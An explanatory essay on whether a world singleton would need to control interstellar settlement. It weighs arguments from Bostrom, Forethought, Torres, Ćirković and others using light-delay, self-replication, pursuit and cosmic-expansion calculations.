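# Whether a global singleton must control space colonization

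## What is a singleton, and why might space settlement undo it?

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not form one eventually. Space settlement could undo a singleton because people or machines that leave for other stars may pass out of reach of any authority at home. Some writers conclude that a singleton would have to control who and what leaves, even if it did almost nothing else.

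Bostrom says a singleton must have two powers. It must be able to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it must be able to exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic would be a singleton, and so would a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine (an AI far more capable than any human being) if nobody else could threaten it or thwart its plans. Bostrom also includes a world in which everyone keeps and enforces one moral code, so a singleton need not be an ordinary world government.

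But a government of the whole Earth would not count as a singleton, he adds, if there were independent colonies in space, or alien civilisations, within reach of Earth. Reach matters because his definition allows the universe to hold many singletons at once, provided they are too far apart to affect one another.

What singletons have in common is the ability to solve global coordination problems, in which each party does what suits it and everyone ends up worse off. Bostrom names four that may matter especially for humanity's future:

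- Arms races cost a great deal even without a war, and with future weapons one could end in extinction.
- A race to colonise space could burn up the cosmic commons, the unowned matter and energy beyond Earth. Here he relies on a model by the economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the cosmic commons*.
- Extreme inequality could follow if one state, group or person gained a decisive technological lead and used it to harm everyone else or to take enormous resources.
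- Evolution could favour efficient beings whose existence contains nothing that we value. A singleton could head this off by changing which ways of life pay.

The idea of a singleton was linked to competition for space from early on. In a mailing-list message, Bostrom (1998) said he was still looking for a really good definition of a singleton, but that the concept had more to do with global efficiency than with unity of mind. A Darwinian race to colonise space, of the sort Hanson had modelled, was therefore incompatible with the hypothesis that a singleton will form, because it would waste resources globally. The hypothesis did not specify what goal this efficiency would serve. One goal a singleton might adopt, he suggested, is to let humans and their successors pursue their own ends without coercion.

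### A singleton that does very little

A correspondent on the list remarked that "noncoercive" and "government" sound odd together. Bostrom replied that, for example, if people existed as uploads, human minds running on computers, a singleton could make it physically impossible for them to hurt one another, steal, or forcibly stop others from joining whatever communities they liked. Hanson said that, in economists' terms, this sounded like a world without market or government failures, which one could describe as optimising something rather than as a set of agents in conflict.

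The later papers keep this picture. Bostrom writes that a machine singleton might act as a "subtle enforcer of certain background conditions", and its inhabitants might hardly notice it from day to day. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom 2004) adds that such a structure need not forbid novelty or experiment, since it could still step in later if something turned malignant. A minimal singleton enforces a few background conditions and leaves everything else to the people who live under it. The closest idea in political philosophy is Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only protects property, enforces contracts and defends against attack.

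A minimal singleton would seem to have no grounds for controlling people who want to leave, since they take nobody's property and break nobody's contract. Anyone who wants it to control them has to explain why leaving differs from the other private choices it tolerates.

### The argument for controlling departures

A blunt version of the explanation turns up in a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, *We shouldn't colonize mars until we have a world government*. One speaker argues that if humanity leaves Earth before it has united, the speed of light will split it for good into competing factions, and that we should therefore forbid settlement of other planets until a world government exists with the technology to manage them. The research organisation Forethought, in *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), makes a fuller case, aimed at other stars and galaxies. Put in order, the reasoning runs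 like this, with "settlement" meaning any self-sustaining outpost beyond Earth, of people or of machines:

1. A settlement or probe can travel beyond the point where anyone at home could recall it.
2. Once there, it can grow into an independent power.
3. Independent powers may race for resources, threaten one another, or do irreversible harm.
4. An authority at home can prevent a departure but cannot undo one.
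5. So even a minimal singleton must control departures.

The claim about recall depends on distance. A light-year, the distance light travels in a year, is about 9.5 trillion kilometres, and the nearest star beyond the Sun is a little over four light-years away. An order sent there and the reply would together take more than eight years. Delays between galaxies are far longer. Forethought observes that if an aggressor conquered a settled galaxy, its neighbours might need millions of years to hear of it and prepare a response. If the claim is false, perhaps because the authority at home can always send a faster ship after the first, that authority could police settlements after they were founded, as states police distant provinces, and could leave departure unrestricted. Something close to this holds inside the solar system. A radio signal takes at most about 22 minutes to reach Mars, so the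 LessWrong speaker's appeal to the speed of light is weak for the planet in the title. Mars might still break away, but for the kinds of reasons that colonies on Earth have.

A settlement that Earth could not recall would matter little if it stayed small. An outpost that depended on spare parts from Earth would threaten nobody, and Earth could control it by stopping shipments. Two hypothetical technologies make it unlikely that settlements would stay small and dependent. A self-replicating probe, often called a von Neumann probe after the mathematician John von Neumann, is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from local material and sends them onward, so one launch could seed many stars without further supplies. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Jordan Stone (2025) estimates a 100 per cent chance that physics permits such machines, which is not an eccentric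 view, since living things already copy themselves. A Dyson swarm is a very large number of solar collectors that orbit a star and capture a sizeable share of its output. The Sun gives off roughly twenty trillion times as much power as humanity now uses, so a settlement with a swarm around a similar star could outgrow today's Earth many times over. Transformative AI, meaning AI that speeds up research and industry enough to change the world economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did, could bring both technologies sooner and remove the need for human settlers.

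A settlement could become immensely strong and stay loyal, in which case expansion would enlarge the singleton. Bostrom considers this possibility in a footnote, where he treats enforcing law over cosmic distances as fundamentally a technical problem. Forethought is more worried about drift. It describes billions of galaxies, each with millions of settled star systems that slowly diverge from their parent civilisations, and considers it statistically inevitable that some will go badly wrong. That conclusion depends on the systems drifting separately. If every settlement began with the same reliable safeguard, the number of settlements would matter far less.

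The most contested premise is that independent powers would do serious damage. Forethought argues that this could be true even if defence is much easier than attack across interstellar distances, because a single rogue system could harm the others without conquering anyone. It could grab unclaimed resources in a wasteful rush, set off a physical catastrophe that spreads at the speed of light, if physics allows one, or create suffering on an astronomical scale that its neighbours couldn't break through its defences to stop. A critic of the premise has to deal with all of these as well as war, while a defender needs only one to be real. It also helps the defender that a settlement can be much too far away to govern and still close enough to destroy you. To control a settlement, an authority has to learn what is happening there and get a response back in time, but a weapon or a spreading catastrophe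 only has to make the trip once.

A reader commenting on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* points out that probes flying apart at close to the speed of light could soon be beyond the reach of any common disaster. On that view, departures make extinction less likely, and banning them would keep everyone exposed to the same accidents. Others accept the danger but think something looser than a singleton could manage it. In *Brightening the Skies*, Crawford takes seriously the political theorist Daniel Deudney's warning that expansion could bring catastrophic interplanetary war and totalitarian rule, but proposes a stronger United Nations or a world space agency in the near term, and federal planetary and interplanetary government in the long run. If the damage really were slight, a singleton could let settlers leave and lose perhaps nothing of value except its status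 as a singleton under Bostrom's definition.

The irreversibility of a launch mostly follows from the earlier points about recall. The fourth step adds that someone can still stop a launch beforehand, so departure is the one point at which an authority has full leverage. If nobody could prevent launches, because the craft were too small, cheap or numerous, demanding control would be pointless, and effort would be better spent on defences or on shaping what the settlers want. If departures were reversible, there would be no reason to decide early. An authority that wrongly forbids a launch can change its mind after a century's delay, but it cannot reverse a launch it wrongly permitted. Bostrom accordingly suggests that a singleton could postpone wide-ranging colonisation until it had the control technology to ensure its own long-term stability. In *The Case Against The Stars* (2026), the philosopher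 Caleb Peppiatt reaches a similar rule from a concern with suffering. He would hold off on "effectively irreversible" processes, including self-replicating probes and independent colonies able to expand further, until someone has demonstrated robust constraints against suffering.

A reader can accept all four premises and still resist the conclusion, which follows only if preventing these harms is one of the minimal singleton's few jobs and if control does less harm than it prevents. The conclusion also assumes that the singleton exists before the first craft leaves, which is why the LessWrong speaker wants a prohibition to come first. Control need not mean confinement, since a singleton may settle space itself. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of a chapter of Bostrom's book on machine superintelligence, a patient singleton that was careful about existential risks could take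 over much of the accessible universe with capabilities no greater than our own intelligence. Forethought wants departures to go ahead, provided that every probe leaving the solar system carries a superintelligent guard to enforce a narrow code.

It is unclear how minimal such an authority would remain. Forethought concedes that the guard might have to monitor every large industrial facility in each star system to catch forbidden launches and weapons. Its surveillance could be very broad even if its list of prohibitions were very short. The authors say they would probably oppose their own scheme without strong guarantees that the guard would enforce only the narrow code.

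### A matter of definition, or of consequences

"A singleton must control space settlement" can mean two things, which are easily confused. One is a claim about the definition of the word. If independent settlements exist within reach, then by Bostrom's definition there is no singleton, just as there is no monopoly once a second firm is selling. Bostrom's 1998 remark that a wasteful race is incompatible with a singleton is a claim of this kind. The definitional claim is true but settles very little, because someone content with an Earth government that lacked authority over distant settlements can reply that they never needed a singleton in so strict a sense.

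The causal claim is that independent settlements would defeat the purposes for which anyone wanted a singleton. It could be false, and it needs evidence about distances, growth, weapons and motives. Bostrom gives a mechanism for the evolutionary problem. Suppose a singleton taxes agents that only work and multiply, and subsidises those that also enjoy friendship, art and play. The policy lowers total output, but this does no damage inside the singleton's domain because the law binds everyone there. A power outside the domain without such a policy grows faster, and in the long run the power with the policy shrinks into insignificance, dies out, or abandons the policy. It may abandon the policy early because it foresees the result. Bostrom argues that only a power without external competitors escapes this pressure. He was writing about rival powers in general, and a fast-growing settlement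 around another star would be one.

Even if defence is strong, a singleton could lose out in a milder way. Bostrom distinguishes between losing resources to a competitor and controlling an ever smaller fraction of the total. A well-defended singleton might suffer only the second, keeping its laws and way of life while faster expanders took the rest of space. He counts that as a disaster too, because resources that could have supported worthwhile lives would go to something else. Whether it is a disaster depends on what the expanders are like and how much one cares about stars that nobody has yet reached.

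The other three coordination problems could return in similar ways. If a settlement armed itself, a disarmed Earth would have to reconsider disarmament. A group that failed to gain a decisive lead in technology under the singleton's supervision might gain one far from it, and nobody could enforce rules against a scramble for new stars on settlers who had already left. These risks end once a settlement is so distant that nothing it does can affect anyone else. At that point it no longer counts against a singleton under the definition and can no longer undo what the singleton achieved. The reader who commented on Stone's essay expects the expansion of the universe to isolate the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies that includes our own, in 100 to 150 billion years. Forethought suggests that its guards could switch themselves off once all reachable stars have been settled and the galaxies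 have drifted out of contact.

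## Can settlements around other stars be governed from home?

A government on Earth would need several years at best to react to events in a settlement around another star. Whether that is too slow depends on what the settlement can do in the meantime. The case for controlling departures is based on the assumptions that a settlement could do a great deal in that time and that no ship sent later could make up the delay.

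### What each delay still allows

The round-trip delay is the time a signal takes to reach a settlement and a reply takes to return. The delays below follow from distance and the speed of light. The right-hand column is a judgement about what kind of rule could work despite that delay.

| Where the settlement is | Round-trip delay | What an authority on Earth could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Mars | 6 to 44 minutes | Issue orders, settle disputes and set budgets within the day |
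| Jupiter and its moons | 1 to 2 hours | Much the same, with local staff handling emergencies |
| Neptune | about 8 hours | Legislate, audit and dismiss officials |
| Proxima Centauri, the nearest star | 8.5 years | Write a constitution, appoint governors, hear appeals that can wait a decade |
| A star 100 light-years away | 200 years | Amend the basic law a few times in a millennium |
| The far edge of the Milky Way | about 150,000 years | Decide what to send, and very little afterwards |

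Governments have coped with longer communication delays than those inside the solar system. The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* cites the runners who carried law and warnings between ancient Israelite communities. Later, European empires ruled distant colonies by letters that spent months at sea.

Moving people and goods to Mars is harder than sending messages there. Jacob Haqq-Misra (2023), in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, notes that deliveries from Earth could reach a Martian settlement about every 26 months, when the two planets are closest. An order would arrive within minutes, but the officers to enforce it might arrive two or three years later. The trip to Neptune is much longer, and took the probe Voyager 2 twelve years. Earth would still have leverage over a settlement that depended on it for spare parts.

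Haqq-Misra points out that interstellar missions would have to be self-sufficient, so Earth loses its control over supplies at about the same distance as it loses timely information. Any instruction a governor at Proxima Centauri receives answers a report sent eight and a half years earlier. Haqq-Misra thinks such delays may "inevitably require some degree of autonomy", which seems an understatement. Autonomy need not mean independence, though, as colonial governors often ignored their instructions and still feared being recalled.

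Bringing an offender home requires a ship. Breakthrough Starshot, a concept for tiny laser-driven probes, aims to reach a fifth of the speed of light. A police ship that could match that speed, and also stop on arrival, would reach Proxima Centauri 21 years after leaving. News of the offence would take a little over four years to reach Earth, so the police would arrive about 25 years after the crime.

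Sending a message to the far edge of the galaxy and getting a reply would take about half as long as our species has existed. No state has lasted a twentieth of that time, so the authority that sent the settlers would almost certainly be gone before their first reply arrived.

### Kohler's claim that interstellar government is impossible

The forum post *Governments Might Prefer Bringing Resources Back to the Solar System*, by a writer working for the research firm Arb Research, gives the name "Impossibility of Interstellar Governance" to the claim that a government in the solar system cannot exercise long-term, effective rule over any colony beyond, at most, the closest handful of stars. The post bases the claim on Kevin Kohler's essay *Cosmic Anarchy and Its Consequences* and calls Kohler's case powerful but not completely conclusive. If the claim is right, a government that founds a settlement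 gives up direct control of everything the settlement goes on to own, and can only choose first settlers whose values it likes and hope that those values last.

The exception for nearby stars could extend to more distant ones, since message round trips of 8.5 and 20 years differ only in degree. How far it extends depends on how quickly the settlement changes. A settlement of a few thousand people who farm and repair their machines will look much the same after 20 years, so Earth could plausibly govern it loosely by sending messages.

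A commenter on the post objected that founders might permanently lock in a settlement's values, and settlers who reliably wanted what home wanted would not need to be governed. The writer had doubted in the post how much long-term control choosing the settlers would give, but agreed that strong lock-in would make governments more willing to let settlements go. The post also gives governments a reason to worry less about settlers drifting from the founders' ideals, because their own successors may drift too, and Earth may abandon those ideals before a settlement a thousand light-years away does.

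Forethought accepts most of this pessimism, partly because it expects settlers in each neighbouring galaxy to strengthen their own defences rather than spend resources punishing an aggressor that attacked someone else. Its proposal to put a guard on every probe would leave Kohler's claim true but largely irrelevant.

The writer suggests that governments might skip settlement altogether. They could send machines to collect energy and matter around other stars and bring them home, provided that the machines either could not found a self-sufficient settlement or could be trusted not to. A government that wants power would gain it this way without creating independent civilisations that it might have to fight. The writer, who has no scientific training and had spent a couple of days on the idea, offers it cautiously, and concedes that hauling resources back wastes some of them and that a large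 settlement could probably defend itself better than unattended machines could.

A more basic difficulty is that the scheme depends on trusting the machines. The writer says they would be especially attractive if they could copy themselves and travel on to further stars, but a machine that mines, builds, copies itself and launches ships already has everything it needs to found a settlement. If engineers could build machines that stayed obedient for centuries without supervision, they could presumably build obedient settlements as well, and the impossibility claim would be much weaker. Otherwise, the harvesters would be as dangerous as settlers.

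### How large a settlement could grow before an answer arrives

Suppose a factory with a mass of a billion kilograms can build a copy of itself in a month, and each copy can do the same. Mercury's mass is about 3.3 × 10²³ kilograms, which is 3.3 × 10¹⁴ times the factory's. The factories would together reach that mass after just over 48 doublings, or about four years. If the first factory were near Proxima Centauri, the message announcing that it had started work would still be on its way to Earth. Earth's reply would arrive about eight and a half years after work began.

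A billion kilograms is much more than anyone would ship between stars, but the starting mass hardly affects the result. Anders Sandberg's *Space races* (2018) mentions earlier proposals for probe payloads ranging from 500 tonnes to 30 grams or less. A 30-gram seed needs 35 extra doublings to become the factory in the example, which brings the total to 83 months, still under seven years.

These calculations leave out heat. Taking Mercury apart means lifting all of its mass out of its own gravity, which needs about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, as much energy as the Sun gives off in 78 minutes. Roughly a third of that is needed in the last month. If even one per cent of the energy stayed behind as heat, the surface would have to reach about 5,300 kelvin to radiate it away, nearly as hot as the surface of the Sun. With the same share left as heat, keeping the surface at 1,000 kelvin would stretch the work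 to about two centuries, although large radiators in orbit might shorten it.

The factory would also need starlight. If building each kilogram takes 100 megajoules, several times what steel takes, doubling every month would require about 38 watts per kilogram of factory. A factory as heavy as Mercury would then use 3 per cent of the output of a star like the Sun. Proxima, a red dwarf, gives off less than a five-hundredth as much light as the Sun, so a factory there could not keep doubling monthly beyond about a twentieth of Mercury's mass, even if it captured all the star's light.

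A factory needs particular elements in particular proportions, and Mercury is mostly iron under a rocky shell. Scarcity would not end growth much sooner, because the last few doublings of exponential growth account for nearly all the mass. If only one per cent of the planet were usable, growth would stop less than seven months earlier.

So the four-year figure is almost certainly wrong for a whole planet. That doesn't help the authority at home much, because a settlement could become a rival with far less than a planet's mass. Everything humans have ever built weighs roughly a trillion tonnes. The factory would match that after 20 doublings, in less than two years, long before heat or scarce elements slowed it down.

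The answer depends mainly on the doubling time. If the factory doubles every year, it needs 20 years to match everything humans have built, enough time for two exchanges of messages with Earth. If it doubles every 20 years, which is closer to how fast the world economy grows, it needs 400 years, enough for 47 exchanges. Nobody has yet built a machine that copies itself from raw rock, so the true doubling time is unknown. Believing that Earth could govern Proxima mostly means assuming slow growth there.

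Earth could use the same machines and would start far ahead, so rapid growth doesn't make a settlement stronger than home. But it does make home's orders depend on the settlement's consent, unless home is prepared to fight several light-years away. Police who arrived at a settlement that had doubled every year for 25 years would face an industry more than thirty times as massive as everything humans have built so far.

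### Catching a ship that has already left

An authority that cannot govern a settlement might still stop the ship on its way there. Sandberg gives the condition for a later, faster ship to overtake an earlier one, in the course of asking when it pays to wait for better engines. Let the first ship travel at speed v₁ and the second at v₂, both as fractions of the speed of light, and let the second leave d years later. Over a distance of L light-years the second ship arrives first if

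L × (1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d.

If a fugitive leaves at half the speed of light (0.5c) and a pursuer follows ten years later at 0.9c, the fugitive takes 2 years to cover each light-year and the pursuer takes 1.11. The pursuer gains 0.89 years per light-year and catches up after about 11 light-years. If the fugitive instead travels at 0.9c and the pursuer at 0.99c, with the same ten-year delay, the pursuer gains only about 0.1 years per light-year and catches up after 99 light-years. Radio travels faster than either ship, so the table also shows where a warning sent on the pursuer's launch day would pass the fugitive.

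| Fugitive's speed | Pursuer's speed | Pursuer draws level at | Time since the fugitive left | Radio warning passes it at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 0.9c | 1.1 light-years | 11 years | 1.1 light-years |
| 0.5c | 0.9c | 11 light-years | 22 years | 10 light-years |
| 0.9c | 0.99c | 99 light-years | 110 years | 90 light-years |
| 0.99c | 0.999c | 1,100 light-years | 1,110 years | 990 light-years |

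Early, slow ships are easy to overtake on long trips. A ship at a tenth of light speed would be little more than a quarter of the way to Proxima when the pursuer reached it. Fast ships are harder to catch, because more than ten thousand stars lie within 99 light-years of the Sun and the fugitive can stop at any of them.

Even the 0.5c fugitive escapes if it heads for the nearest star. It reaches Proxima after eight and a half years, before the pursuer has left Earth, and its settlement is six years old when the pursuer arrives. With monthly doubling, the settlement has doubled more than 70 times by then, so the pursuer faces something far larger than the original ship.

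Real chases would probably be harder for the pursuer than the formula suggests. At 0.9c, each kilogram carries about eight times as much energy as at 0.5c. The pursuer also has to brake if it wants to board the fugitive, or to stop at the destination and wait. By Sandberg's formula, a fusion rocket must weigh about a hundred times as much as its payload to stop from 0.5c, and more than 200,000 times as much to stop from 0.9c. A pursuer that only wanted to destroy the fugitive could ram it without braking, but would still have to find a small, dark object that might have changed course.

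The thin gas between the stars also limits how fast ships can travel, because it hits a fast ship like a beam of radiation. Sandberg calculates that a one-metre cube would heat to the melting point of iron at about 99.7 per cent of light speed. A long, thin craft could go faster, but once a fugitive and its pursuer both reach the limit, the fugitive keeps any head start.

The ten-year head start is arbitrary, and the distances in the table shrink in proportion to it. If home kept interceptors ready and launched them within a month, the 0.99c pursuer would catch the 0.9c fugitive less than one light-year out. That is a serious objection to the idea that a ship cannot be recalled once it leaves. But home would need a standing fleet at the edge of the solar system and a watch on every launch, which would mean it was already controlling departures.

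### Where the expansion of space cuts settlements off

Over very long distances, the expansion of the universe separates settlements. Gravity holds our Local Group of galaxies together, but the space between such groups is expanding at an accelerating rate, so light that leaves Earth today will never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord puts this limit at 16.5 billion light-years, measured in present-day distances. About 20 billion galaxies lie within it, less than 5 per cent of those in the observable universe. An encyclopedia chapter, *The Expanding Universe* (2025), gives the same distance and adds that most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a long-exposure photograph of distant space, are already beyond it.

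Craft that travel at almost the speed of light can reach 20 billion galaxies. Slower craft can reach far fewer, because volume grows with the cube of distance. A ship that averages a tenth of light speed gets a tenth as far and can reach a thousandth of the matter.

About three galaxies become unreachable every year, but Ord does not take this as a reason to hurry. Waiting a million years would lose about 0.02 per cent of the reachable galaxies, a hundred million years about 2 per cent and a billion years about 20 per cent. He reckons that a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the chance of success by even one part in five billion. An authority that wanted to keep ships at home until it knew how to govern them could therefore wait a very long time and lose little, as long as nobody else went first.

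Ord calculates that the Local Group will become isolated in about 150 billion years, and he cites two other estimates, of 100 and 175 billion years. He divides the history of the universe at that point into an era of connection, when war or ideology in one place can still spread to others, and an era of isolation, when it can't.

The physicist S. Jay Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, works out how much conversation is possible before then. He treats the 16.6 billion light-years that light can still cover as a budget. (His figure differs slightly from Ord's.) A voyage to a galaxy at distance R, at a fraction v of light speed, spends R/v of the budget, because that is how far light would have gone in the same time. Each message in either direction spends another R. A settlement can therefore exchange n messages with home, taking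 turns and starting with its own first report, only if

R/v + nR ≤ 16.6 billion light-years.

If ships travel close to the speed of light, only an eighth of the volume they eventually settle can send even one message home, and only a twenty-seventh can also receive a reply. Slower ships settle less space, but a larger share of it can communicate with home. At about 0.26c, half of the final volume can send at least one message home.

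In this picture, a settlement too far away to send a message home cannot send a weapon or anything else either. Orders sent from home soon after the launch might still reach it, but home would never learn whether anyone had obeyed them. Olson compares settling such places to settling the inside of a black hole. Home cannot govern these settlements and they cannot endanger it, though they could still harm settlements closer to them, which home may care about. He also notes that an agent interested only in its own galaxy would gain nothing from expanding that far and would stop. A civilisation in which the settlers of each new galaxy have their own reasons to settle the next one would keep going, however much its values changed on the way.

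The argument for control therefore concerns settlements that can still affect home but that home cannot effectively govern. If ships travel near light speed, settlements in an eighth of the reachable volume can send at least one signal home, and so can do harm there, but home can get an answer back to only a twenty-seventh of the volume. So home could not reply even once to settlements in about seven-tenths of the region from which they could harm it. Closer in, replies are possible but rare. Olson's upper bound is about 2,770 messages before the end of time for NGC 300, the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group, and about 70 for a supercluster 230 million light-years away.

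The expansion of the universe never makes settlements within the Local Group safe from one another, because its galaxies don't drift apart. A settlement on the other side of the Milky Way will always be within striking distance.

Probes flying apart at high speed would not soon outrun a common disaster either, as a commenter on Jordan Stone's essay pointed out, because speeds close to that of light do not simply add. Two probes that leave home in opposite directions at 0.7c each separate at about 0.94c as measured from either one, so a signal from one can still catch the other. Cosmic expansion eventually puts them out of each other's reach. The commenter, who had asked an AI model, said this would take about 20 billion years, while Olson's budget gives nearer 10 billion for craft that keep up their speed. The two figures are of the same order, and both leave plenty of time for things to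 go wrong.

All of these limits assume that the universe's expansion will keep accelerating as it does in the standard model of cosmology, in which dark energy causes the acceleration and has a constant density. Recent measurements have put that in some doubt. According to *Everyone wants something better than ΛCDM* (2025), a review of challenges to the standard model, the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument collaboration combined its map of galaxy distances with other data and found evidence, at more than three standard deviations, that dark energy changes over time. In *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, Ioannis Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025) find compelling evidence that dark energy is now weakening. One model they fitted favours, at 93.8 per cent, a future that may end with the universe collapsing. That result comes from a single model, and the evidence that dark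 energy changes over time is short of the five standard deviations that physicists usually want before they claim a discovery.

Ord says that his limits would need a new analysis if the acceleration of the universe's expansion turned out not to last. If the expansion were slow enough, there would be no horizon, and a ship could in principle reach any galaxy given enough time. Anything a hostile settlement sent back could also eventually reach home, so settlements at any distance could threaten it.

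## Would independent settlements fight or threaten one another?

The philosopher Phil Torres, who now publishes as Émile P. Torres, argued in the journal *Futures* in 2018 that settlements spread across the stars probably would not leave each other alone. Torres summarised the argument in *Nautilus* the same year.

### Torres's case for delay

Torres expects settlers to become increasingly different from one another. People on different planets, or in rotating habitats in open space, would live under different conditions, and natural selection would slowly turn them into different species. Technology would do the same much faster, since people could redesign their own bodies and brains. Languages, religions and governments would diverge as well. Eventually, one group might wonder whether members of another were conscious, and so whether hurting them was wrong.

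Settlements this strange to one another would struggle to build trust. Each would arm in case the other attacked, and each would see the other's weapons as a sign of a coming attack. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, and it can cause a war that neither side wanted. People on Earth escape it by living under a state that punishes attackers, which the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes called the Leviathan. Torres thinks nobody could build one between the stars, for much the same reason that Kohler thinks interstellar government is impossible. Torres compares an interstellar Leviathan to a police force that arrives three weeks after the robbery.

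Without police, settlements could still try to deter attacks by threatening to strike back. Torres doubts that this would work either, because with billions of settlements a victim might not know whom to punish, and weapons have often outpaced the defences against them. A settlement that could be destroyed in one moment of weakness has reason to worry about what a neighbour might do in a thousand years, and so has a reason to attack first. Torres seems to overstate the difficulty of identifying attackers. A laser beam arrives from the direction of whoever fired it, and survivors could trace a projectile's path backwards, so an attacker would have to move its weapons elsewhere before firing to hide its identity.

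Torres concludes that delay is "immensely desirable, and the longer the delay, the better". The philosopher John Danaher explains in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018) that Torres is replying to Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of an acceptable outcome for humanity, and prefers to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Danaher points out that the premises support only the conclusion that settlers could not rule out a catastrophic war. That is enough to justify delay for someone who considers only worst cases, because a galaxy at war could contain far more suffering than an empty one, but anyone who also considers probabilities needs to know how likely war is.

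Danaher thinks independent settlements are not very likely to fight or threaten one another. Hobbes's trap requires people who compete for the same things and can see one another doing it, and he asks why he should care what his neighbours 200 light-years away are up to. He thinks a crowded Earth with limited resources may be more dangerous. This is a good reply to the idea that settlements would fight over resources, but it is weaker against the idea that they would fight out of fear, because whether you should care about distant neighbours depends on what they can do to you from there.

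### Deudney and the Solar System

Deudney's *Dark Skies* (2020), which inspired Torres's paper before the book was published, extends this worry to the Solar System. As Stone recalls the book, Deudney treats a self-sustaining colony on Mars as the point of no return, because its culture would diverge from Earth's and Earth could no longer control it. The colony could be dangerous without exotic weapons, because people who can steer an asteroid away from Earth can also steer one towards it. A rock a kilometre across that hits at 20 kilometres a second releases about 65,000 megatons, more than ten times the yield of all the world's nuclear weapons.

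In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2019) replies to Torres that it is naive to expect a Mars colony to lead to new species and deadly conflict any more than life on Earth will. He considers communication delays of minutes or hours trivial, and he compares delays of years or decades to those that ancient empires lived with, especially if people come to live much longer. He thinks only delays of millennia would cause the problems Torres describes.

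Earth could send orders to Mars within an hour, which answers Torres's point about policing. It does less to answer Deudney, who worries that Mars would not obey them. An independent, well-armed Mars would be something like a new nuclear power, close enough to attack and to bargain with. Several nuclear powers have coexisted so far, though not for very long.

Military writers disagree about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage even in Earth orbit. Brian Goodman argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* that better technology, mobility and tracking favour attackers. An essay in The Space Review draws on the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz to argue that defence is the stronger form of war in space, as on the ground. Both works concern satellites that a missile can reach in minutes or hours, so neither conclusion applies to settlements around other stars.

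### Would they have anything to fight about?

Hobbes gave three motives for violence: competition for scarce things, fear, and the wish for a fearsome reputation. Ćirković's strongest reply concerns competition. Except where one side has vastly better technology, he expects defenders to have an advantage of orders of magnitude in reconnaissance, supply and the ability to concentrate their forces. Defenders who were losing could also destroy whatever the attackers had come to take. A settlement that wanted more energy could instead go to one of billions of undefended stars. He thinks this would hold even if settlers had taken 99 per cent of the galaxy, because at least a billion stars would remain.

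Some people fight to spread a faith or an ideology. Ćirković thinks they would find it easier to send their ideas by radio or in self-copying software, and notes that religions today expand more through television preachers than through crusades. He admits he cannot rule out a movement fanatical enough to ignore the odds.

He is less convincing about fear. He argues that aggression, territoriality and favouritism towards kin come from natural selection, and that beings that copy their minds and design their descendants would leave these traits behind. But two peaceful settlements can still fall into a security dilemma if neither can be sure about the other, and strange new minds would make it harder to be sure. A race for new stars could also select for the fastest expanders, whatever traits their ancestors had left behind.

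Ćirković also dismisses Torres's talk of weapons that could destroy galaxies. Scattering the stars of the Milky Way would take about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, equivalent to converting more than 3,000 Suns entirely into energy, and would last tens of millions of years. This is correct, but Torres's argument doesn't require destroying a galaxy. Blowing apart one Earth-sized planet around each of 100 billion stars would take tens of millions of times less energy, and killing only the inhabitants would take far less than that.

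His moral objection is that Torres's argument proves too much. If diversity leads to war, governments should also suppress it on Earth, where enemies live much closer together. He finds that conclusion repugnant, and thinks the objection may count against Bostrom's singleton too. However, he leaves out Torres's premise that diversity leads to war where no authority can keep the peace. Many states on Earth keep the peace among people who disagree deeply.

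### Attack and defence between stars

Whether fear would lead to war depends largely on the offence-defence balance, meaning the resources an attacker needs to overcome each unit of a defender's resources. In June 2025 Stone argued that offence would have the advantage between star systems, though he said most people he had talked to disagreed. He noted that nuclear weapons can destroy within an hour a country that took centuries to build, and he could not imagine a defence against self-replicating probes that study defences and redesign themselves to get past them. He allowed that defence might have the advantage until civilisations could use the whole energy output of a star.

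Stone later reversed his view. He now puts the balance at about 1 to 5 in favour of defence, and thinks it could be as much as 1 to 20. At 1 to 5, a settlement with a Dyson swarm could hold off an equal swarm's entire output with a fifth of its own. Stone acknowledges that these ratios are his opinion. Since nobody has built a Dyson swarm or fired anything at another star, a range from 5 to 20 is probably much too narrow.

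Much of his case depends on distance. A projectile travels more slowly than the light from its launch, so a watching defender sees the launch before the projectile arrives. If the attacker is L light-years away and the projectile travels at a fraction v of light speed, the defender has L × (1/v − 1) years of warning.

| Distance to the attacker | Projectile at 0.5c | Projectile at 0.9c | Projectile at 0.99c | Laser |
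|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 light-years (Proxima Centauri) | 4.2 years | 6 months | 16 days | none |
| 100 light-years | 100 years | 11 years | 1 year | none |
| 2.5 million light-years (Andromeda galaxy) | 2.5 million years | 280,000 years | 25,000 years | none |

A defender can add to the warning by surrounding its star with a cloud of debris. The first wave of an attack hits the debris and lights it up, which gives the defender time to move its solar collectors or throw more dust in the way. The defender can also push projectiles aside with lasers. A projectile moving at 0.9c towards a planet the size of Earth will miss if a laser gives it a sideways speed of about 20 centimetres a second while it is a light-year away. The projectile may have thrusters to correct its course, so the laser has to push harder than they do. But the defender can draw power from its star, while the projectile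 is limited to the energy it carries.

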